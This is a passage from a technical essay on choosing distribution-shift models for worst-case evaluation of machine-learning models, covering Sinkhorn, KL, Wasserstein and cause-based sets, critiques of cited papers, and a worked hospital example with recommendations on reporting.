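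A new input increases the Sinkhorn distance by its distance from the old record plus an amount that is larger where ν is thin. If ν is centred on the data, both terms are large for a distant input, and an input outside the support of ν is excluded at any radius. Absolute continuity is therefore required again, now with respect to ν instead of P. If ν is a bell curve, no Sinkhorn ball contains a distribution concentrated on the new device's four exact readings, or even on the original four. The worst-case distribution has the same support as ν, but others in the ball may have a smaller one. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) overstate this in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* when they write that every distribution in the ball has the same support as ν.

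With squared distance as the ground cost, a ν of uniform density, and η = 0.02, the smallest nonempty ball contains only the smoothed sample, in which each record is spread into a bell curve of standard deviation 0.1. The model with four correct answers has an error rate of 4.5% on this smoothed sample. Increasing the radius by 0.0015 raises its worst-case error to 13.6%, compared with 14.6% for the KL ball of radius 0.075 around the same smoothed sample. Wang and colleagues prove that the worst case in the corresponding KL ball is always at least as high. Distributions in the KL ball can shift probability from one record's cloud to another's, while in the Sinkhorn ball each cloud keeps its record's weight.

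Because those weights are fixed, a change in frequencies still has to be represented as movement. Chen and colleagues class Sinkhorn balls as a hybrid of f-divergence and transport, but the f-divergence only smooths the movement. Cescon and colleagues prove that when ν is a probability distribution, the Sinkhorn ball lies inside the transport ball of the same radius and shrinks as η grows. Covering the ageing shift therefore requires at least as large a radius with the penalty as without it, and the Sinkhorn ball doesn't solve the problem that the stability score was designed for.

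### Shifts generated by a diffusion model

Wen and colleagues use a diffusion model to generate the test distribution. They start with a model trained on the original data and adjust it so that its samples cause worse decisions. A penalty keeps the model's training loss on the original data within a set limit. This limits KL(P‖Q) rather than KL(Q‖P), so the allowed test distributions can include both new inputs and changed frequencies.

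KL(P‖Q) rises by the same amount for a nearby new input as for a distant one, so any preference for nearby inputs must come from the network. The budget only weakly limits distant samples, because the training loss mostly evaluates the network on noisy copies of the original records. This makes it hard to predict which shifts the set contains.

Wen and colleagues used the method to train predictors of a language-model service's workload. They trained on 751 sequences from conversations in 2023 and tested on seven datasets. The table gives the regret, the share of the best achievable performance that the resulting decisions lost.

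| Test data | Diffusion set | KL ball | Wasserstein ball | No robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Coding requests, 2023 and 2024 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Average of all seven datasets | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The diffusion set did best on every dataset, but not necessarily because it allowed for new inputs. Compared with training without robustness, it lowered regret by 60% on the 2023 conversations, which came from almost the same distribution as the training data, and by 55% on average over all seven datasets. Much of the gain may therefore come from more varied training data. Adding copies of the training data with 5% of their values set to zero was enough to bring the average regret down to 0.28, close to the result for the KL ball.

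A budget of 0.03 worked best. Smaller budgets kept the generated data too close to the training data, and larger ones trained the predictor for irrelevant shifts. When the search is used to evaluate a fixed model, the risk it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case in the set, because it covers only the distributions that one network can generate and may miss the worst of those.

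## Which shift model should an evaluation use?

The choice depends on what is likely to change after the test: how often each kind of case occurs, the inputs themselves, or the correct answers for given inputs. Arjovsky concludes that no single method generalizes to every kind of shift, because strong assumptions often fail in practice and weak ones bring no improvement. Evaluators face a similar problem, since a narrow shift model may leave out the real shift and a wide one gives almost every model a bad score.

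### When the mix of cases changes

Researchers who prefer reweighting usually worry about people who are already in the data but in small numbers. The worst case consists of real records, so a doctor can read them and judge whether such patients could become more common. Reweighting also doesn't require a definition of distance between patients. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) criticize earlier shift models, including f-divergence and Wasserstein balls, as mathematically convenient but hard to interpret. They prefer a guarantee that non-specialists can understand, such as good performance on every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the data.

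The evaluator chooses the attributes that define a subpopulation, such as age and region, and a minimum share α. The evaluation covers every group with at least that share, whatever its combination of attributes, so the evaluator doesn't have to list the vulnerable groups beforehand. The density ratio can't exceed 1/α, and the worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst-off share α of the population. Many combinations of attributes occur too rarely to measure their average loss directly. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, average its highest predictions on separate data, and correct for its errors.

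If the attributes include everything about a record, even its label, the worst-case error is the ordinary error rate divided by α, capped at 100%. At α = 20%, a 5% error rate becomes 25%. Models rank in the same order as they do by ordinary error rate, as in the theorem of Hu and colleagues. If the attributes are only age and region, two models with the same ordinary error rate can have different worst-case errors.

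Li and colleagues tested the method on models that sort satellite images into 62 types of land use. They compared three standard models with one based on CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The attributes were each image's metadata, such as location and cloud cover.

| Model | Loss, images up to 2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
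|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

The DenseNet with invariant training had the lowest average loss on the older images. The CLIP-based model did best on the worst-case test on those same images, and it also did best on the later ones. This is a useful success for the worst-case test, but it covers only one dataset and four models, and CLIP's much larger training set may explain its robustness better than its performance on any subpopulation does.

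*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) fixes a tolerable loss instead of a group size. It defines stability as the smallest KL(Q‖P) that raises a model's average loss to a threshold. This is the reweighting-only case of the later score by Blanchet and colleagues. A model with a 5% error rate and a threshold of 20% has a stability of 0.14. Engineers usually know what error rate they would tolerate, but few could say what KL divergence to expect.

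In their main example, Namkoong and colleagues used a 2015 US health survey to train three models to predict whether a person on a low income had recently visited a doctor. They allowed only ten variables, such as employment and Medicaid enrolment, to shift. LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, had the lowest error rate (14.9%) but also the lowest stability (0.64). Logistic regression had an error rate of 15.0% and a stability of 0.97. LightGBM became much less accurate on data from later years because it relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. The stability score was less reliable for finer comparisons, since a random forest scored only 0.71 but held up about as well as logistic regression.

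Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that KL excludes new inputs, but they consider this a minor limitation because they work with the distribution of losses, which often has a long continuous tail. That is reasonable for something like the cost of delays in a queue, but their estimator uses only recorded losses. If the threshold is higher than every loss on record, the estimated stability is infinite, even though a new kind of input could easily produce a loss above the threshold.

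### When the inputs change

Reweighting can miss a serious weakness when a result depends on a single record. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) measure the stability of a statistic, such as the slope of a regression line, by the smallest KL(Q‖P) that brings it to zero. The s-value is e^(−KL), so it is close to 1 for a fragile result and 0 when no reweighting can bring the statistic to zero. For Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with nearly identical regression lines and p-values, they report s-values of 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0, so the last two datasets look perfectly stable.

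In the fourth dataset, ten of the eleven points have the same horizontal coordinate, so the slope depends entirely on where the other point lies. Lowering that point by 5.5 makes the slope zero. Averaged over all eleven points, the move is 0.5, so a W_1 ball of radius 0.5 contains the change if the ground cost lets the vertical coordinate move. No KL ball contains it, because the distributions in a KL ball can only reweight the existing points.

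The case for transport is strongest when an evaluator has no examples of the changed inputs but knows roughly how far they can move. A manufacturer may state how closely two devices agree, a file format may round each value to a known step, and an attacker may have to keep a change too small to notice. Arjovsky's examples include noisier images, images of lower resolution and inputs from malicious users. The radius is in the units of the data, and the evaluator can generate the worst-case inputs and show them to an expert. Transport works less well for changes such as a new background, which can produce a large pixel distance even when the meaning of the image hardly changes.

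### When the correct answers change

The relation between inputs and labels can also change. Suppose doctors discover that half of the hospital's 50-year-olds with a reading of 100 have an early form of the disease. The patients' ages and readings stay the same, but the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 25%, and the crude model's error rate rises from 20% to 35%.

Any distance between the inputs alone is zero here. As with the ageing population, no Wasserstein ball with fixed labels contains the shift, because the overall share of ill patients changes and moving inputs can change only the share at a particular reading. KL(Q‖P) between whole records is infinite, since no ill patient in the old data was 50 with a reading of 100. An evaluator could count a change of label as a finite distance κ, but a W_1 ball of radius r would then allow a share r/κ of the labels to change, including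 diagnoses that nobody doubts.

Changes of this kind seem to be common in tabular data. In census and traffic data from different places and years, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found 169 pairs in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. They attributed 80% of these drops mainly to changes in the relation between inputs and labels. (The figure is 87% in a second count, of pairs where such changes explain over half of the drop.) They suspect the main cause is missing features, such as economic conditions that affect income but aren't in the table. For images, people usually assign the label by looking at the picture, so the input contains most of what determines the label.

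These figures don't show how often new inputs cause failures. The study selected cases with large drops, and census questions are nearly the same everywhere, so census data can't reproduce a new device or file format. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on tabular data has paid little attention to changes in the features themselves.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025) extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs of distributions, and again found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common. Robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the shift model or its radius. That result concerns training, whereas in an evaluation of a fixed model, the shift model directly determines the worst-case risk.

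### Finding the cause of a past drop

If the hospital has labelled data from an earlier shift, it can measure what caused the drop in accuracy. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describes a method that he developed with Tiffany Cai and Steve Yadlowsky. It uses a shared distribution of inputs whose density is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is high only where both p and q are high. The method compares the model's loss in three steps:

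1. It moves from the old inputs to the shared inputs, keeping the old relation to the labels. The difference comes from changed frequencies.
2. It keeps the shared inputs but switches to the new relation. The difference comes from changed answers.
3. It moves from the shared inputs to the new ones, keeping the new relation. The difference comes mainly from inputs that were absent or rare in the old data.

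In practice, a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones supplies the weights. For the crude model, the exact results are as follows.

| Shift | Old error | Changed frequencies | Changed answers | New inputs | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population ages | 20% | +10 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Half of the 50-year-olds have early disease | 20% | 0 | +15 | 0 | 35% |
| Half of the devices add 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 | +15 | 35% |

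Each cause has a different remedy. Reweighting may correct changed frequencies, and new inputs need new labelled examples. If the answers have changed, the hospital needs fresh labels or a feature that explains the change. Namkoong gives the example of an income-prediction model trained in California and applied in Puerto Rico. Language affects income, but the model didn't include it, and adding it improved performance in Puerto Rico. The method can't analyse a complete support shift. If the hospital replaces every device, no old reading occurs in the new data, so there is no shared distribution.

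No shift model can supply information that the old data lack. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, warns that the source data may reveal little about the target when the relation between features and labels changes. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the new setting helped considerably. They also suggest collecting data where models trained on the old and new settings disagree most, instead of sampling evenly from the new population.

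### Shift models based on causes

An evaluator who knows how the data are generated can let one part of that process change and hold the rest fixed. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a model that predicts disease from a laboratory result and from whether a doctor ordered the test. Doctors order the test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones, so the order itself helps predict disease. A new testing policy would change these rates without changing the disease or what the test measures.

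The first shift model is the worst 20% subpopulation within each group. Since 27% of healthy patients have a test and 27% of sick patients don't, a 20% subpopulation can consist entirely of tested patients in the healthy group and entirely of untested patients in the sick group. The worst case is therefore a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is an absurd policy even though every record is real.

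Thams and colleagues instead add a number δ to the log-odds of testing, where the log-odds of a probability s are ln(s/(1 − s)). If δ is the same for everyone and stays between −2 and 2, the testing rate ranges from 5% to 73% for healthy patients and from 27% to 95% for sick ones. At every δ, doctors test sick patients more often than healthy ones. In their simulation, lowering the log-odds of testing hurt the model more than raising them by the same amount. This would be harder to learn from an f-divergence ball, which has no parameter for the direction of the change.

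With many parameters, searching for the worst δ by reweighting is slow and noisy. For small shifts, they use a quadratic approximation:

loss after the shift ≈ loss before + a · δ + ½ · b · δ²

Here a is the average covariance between the loss and whether the patient had a test, among patients who share disease status and any other attributes that affect testing. If the model does worse on tested patients than on similar untested ones, a is positive and more testing raises the loss. The old data also determine b. In an experiment on predicting gender from synthetic faces, 31 parameters controlled how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick occurred together. The quadratic method found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, while a direct search with reweighting lowered it only to 88.9%.

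Thams and colleagues prove that every distribution in their set has the same support as P, so these shifts still add no new inputs. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't cover changes in how images look when their attributes stay the same. An evaluator can instead parameterize a change to the inputs themselves, for example by adding a constant between −5 and 5 to every reading. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss over a cause-based set will look too low if the chosen parameters miss an important change.

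### A language-model example

Small changes in the wording of an instruction can greatly change a language model's response, so several methods search for good instructions automatically. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) adds a worst-case criterion to this search. An open model writes candidate instructions, ChatGPT follows them on validation examples, and the search favours instructions that do well under the worst weighting of the tasks. According to the abstract, the shift model is an f-divergence ball around the evaluation distribution.

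According to the implementation section, the ball uses Wasserstein distance with a radius of 0.1. The support would be the same under any other distance, because the algorithm changes only the weights on a fixed list of tasks. It also averages the scores within each task, so it doesn't give more weight to a task's harder prompts.

Over 32 tasks, mean accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 gains, 8 ties and 6 losses. The evidence for worst-case robustness is much weaker. The lowest accuracy on any task was 15% both with and without the robust search, and on the eight tasks where the original method scored below 50%, the average gain was only 0.4 percentage points. In the abstract, accuracy at rewriting text in a formal style rises from 61% to between 85% and 90% under shift, but in the full list of results it rises from 63% to 68%. The tables that should compare the methods under shift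 are mostly blank.

Even with better results, the claim would cover only new mixtures of the listed tasks. Users might start sending prompts in a new language, or documents that contain hidden instructions. These inputs have zero weight in every ball, so a good worst-case score gives no information about them. To account for them, an evaluator has to write or collect examples, or assume that a stated share of prompts can be arbitrary.

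The same mismatch appears in work on training language models from people's choices between answers. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, propose versions based on Wasserstein, KL and chi-square balls. Their opening diagram shows no overlap between future users and training users. A Wasserstein ball around the training data could contain that shift, but a KL or chi-square ball can't. Their KL algorithm, for instance, works by reweighting the training examples.

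### A hospital with three expected changes

Suppose the hospital wants to keep using the crude model, which flags readings above 104, and expects an older population, a new device and possibly a new disease. A single ball large enough to include all three shifts would also include many that nobody expects, so it makes sense to start with a separate shift model for each.

The radius should reflect how much populations have shifted before. Suppose the hospital has records from nine similar hospitals, and the highest average patient age among them is 67, compared with 53 at home. If the next population comes from the same range of hospitals, there is a one in ten chance that its average age will be higher than at all nine. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 hospitals. Comparing every pair of hospitals gives more distances but not more independent evidence, because each hospital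 appears in many pairs.

Each past change should also be measured using the same quantity that the shift model limits. A modest sample is enough to estimate an average age, but an estimated KL or Wasserstein distance between full records can be mostly sampling error, so it should be compared with the estimate obtained when there is no shift.

To model the older population, the evaluator can multiply the weight of each age by a fixed factor for every extra ten years, choosing the factor that brings the average age to 67. That factor is 1.88, and it changes the shares of the four records to 11%, 16%, 38% and 35%. Only record C is predicted incorrectly, so the worst-case error is 38%. The actual error after the population ages is 30%, and the smallest KL ball that contains the aged population gives a worst-case error of 64%.

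For the new device, suppose the hospital measured stored samples on both the outgoing and incoming devices at nine past replacements, and no reading moved by more than 5. A W_∞ ball of radius 5, with ages and diagnoses held fixed, gives a worst-case error of 50%, the same error as when a device adds 5 to every reading. A W_1 ball of the same radius gives 77%, because it lets some readings move much farther. For an imaging model with a new scanner, limits on noise, contrast and resolution would make more sense than a limit on pixel distance.

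Neither old records nor small changes to them are a good guide to the new disease. The evaluator can assume that up to 5% of future patients have the disease and that the model may be wrong about all of them. With an error rate of 20% on the other patients, the worst-case error is 0.95 × 20% + 5%, or 24%. This average doesn't show the main danger, which is that the model might miss every patient with the new disease. There may also be too few past outbreaks to justify the 5% figure. The hospital therefore needs real cases from wherever the disease appears first, and until it has them it should report the error rate for these patients as unknown.

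| Expected change | What may change | Limit | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older population | Shares of ages, by a constant factor per decade | Average age of 67 | 38% |
| New device | Each reading, with age and diagnosis fixed | 5 points | 50% |
| New disease | Any feature or diagnosis, for some patients | 5% of patients | 24% |

The changes may also happen together, and the joint worst case isn't just the individual worst cases combined. Within the same limits, the highest joint error is about 58%, and it occurs at an average age of about 62, not 67, because further ageing adds more 80-year-olds, whom the model still classifies correctly. The criterion of Blanchet and colleagues allows movement and reweighting together, but its general penalties don't reflect these specific limits.

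### Checking and choosing the limit

When past data aren't available, an evaluator can set α to the size of a group that the evaluation must protect, as Li and colleagues suggest. In a dataset of 4,788 patients on the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up 5% of the patients, so they set α to 5%. At that size, dosage models had a loss of up to six times the average. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating an s-value above 0.6, which corresponds to a KL below 0.51, as a sign of instability. But they say the threshold should depend on the shift expected between settings. The ageing of the hospital's population has a KL of 0.46, so a result that fails at 0.51 would fail under a shift only slightly larger than one the hospital already expects.

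The evaluator should then look at the worst distribution as well as its error rate. In the worst case for the KL ball large enough to include the aged population, the share of 80-year-olds falls from 10% to under 5%. An older population with fewer 80-year-olds is implausible, so the 64% error rate is a poor forecast. For the device, staff can re-measure stored samples to check whether readings near the threshold move as they do in the worst case.

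Namkoong compared worst-case distributions with real data from other US states and found that they didn't match. When he and his colleagues trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball, accuracy in the worst state improved in one task, but overall accuracy across the states dropped a lot. An evaluator with data from several sites can also check whether worst-case distributions match the real data.

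A high loss may also reflect a hard problem rather than a weak model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients, which makes it hard to define the worst case well. After the device adds 5, a model with a threshold of 120 would make no mistakes, so the crude model's 50% error rate comes from its fixed threshold. In the early-disease example, no model that uses only age and reading can have an error rate below 15%, because half of the 50-year-olds are ill and those features don't distinguish the ill from the healthy. Reducing the error below 15% would require another test.

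### What to report

A worst-case error rate is hard to interpret without the shift model used to compute it. For the new device, the hospital could report that the error rate stays at or below 50% if each reading moves by at most 5 points and the patients' ages and diagnoses don't change. It should add that the largest movement in nine past replacements was 5 points, and that the new errors come from healthy 50-year-olds whose readings rise from 100 to above 104. A reader can then judge whether the 5-point limit is realistic and see which patients are at risk.

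For an f-divergence, the evaluation report should give the direction as well as the name, since KL(Q‖P) excludes new inputs and KL(P‖Q) excludes the loss of old ones. It should also state whether the definition requires absolute continuity, because this determines whether a total variation ball allows new inputs. For a Wasserstein distance, it should give p, the ground cost, the units of each feature and the penalty for changing a label. If the distance uses an embedding, the report should name the network.

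The results also depend on the loss and the method of calculation. Cross-entropy and the error rate can rank models differently. A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, while a certificate gives an upper bound, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Reporting worst-case error at a single radius is seldom enough. The crude model's worst-case error stays at 20% when readings can move by up to 4 points, jumps to 50% just above that, and reaches 90% once they can move by more than 14. Reporting only the result for a radius of 4 would make the model look unaffected by a new device, even though at least one past replacement moved readings by 5.
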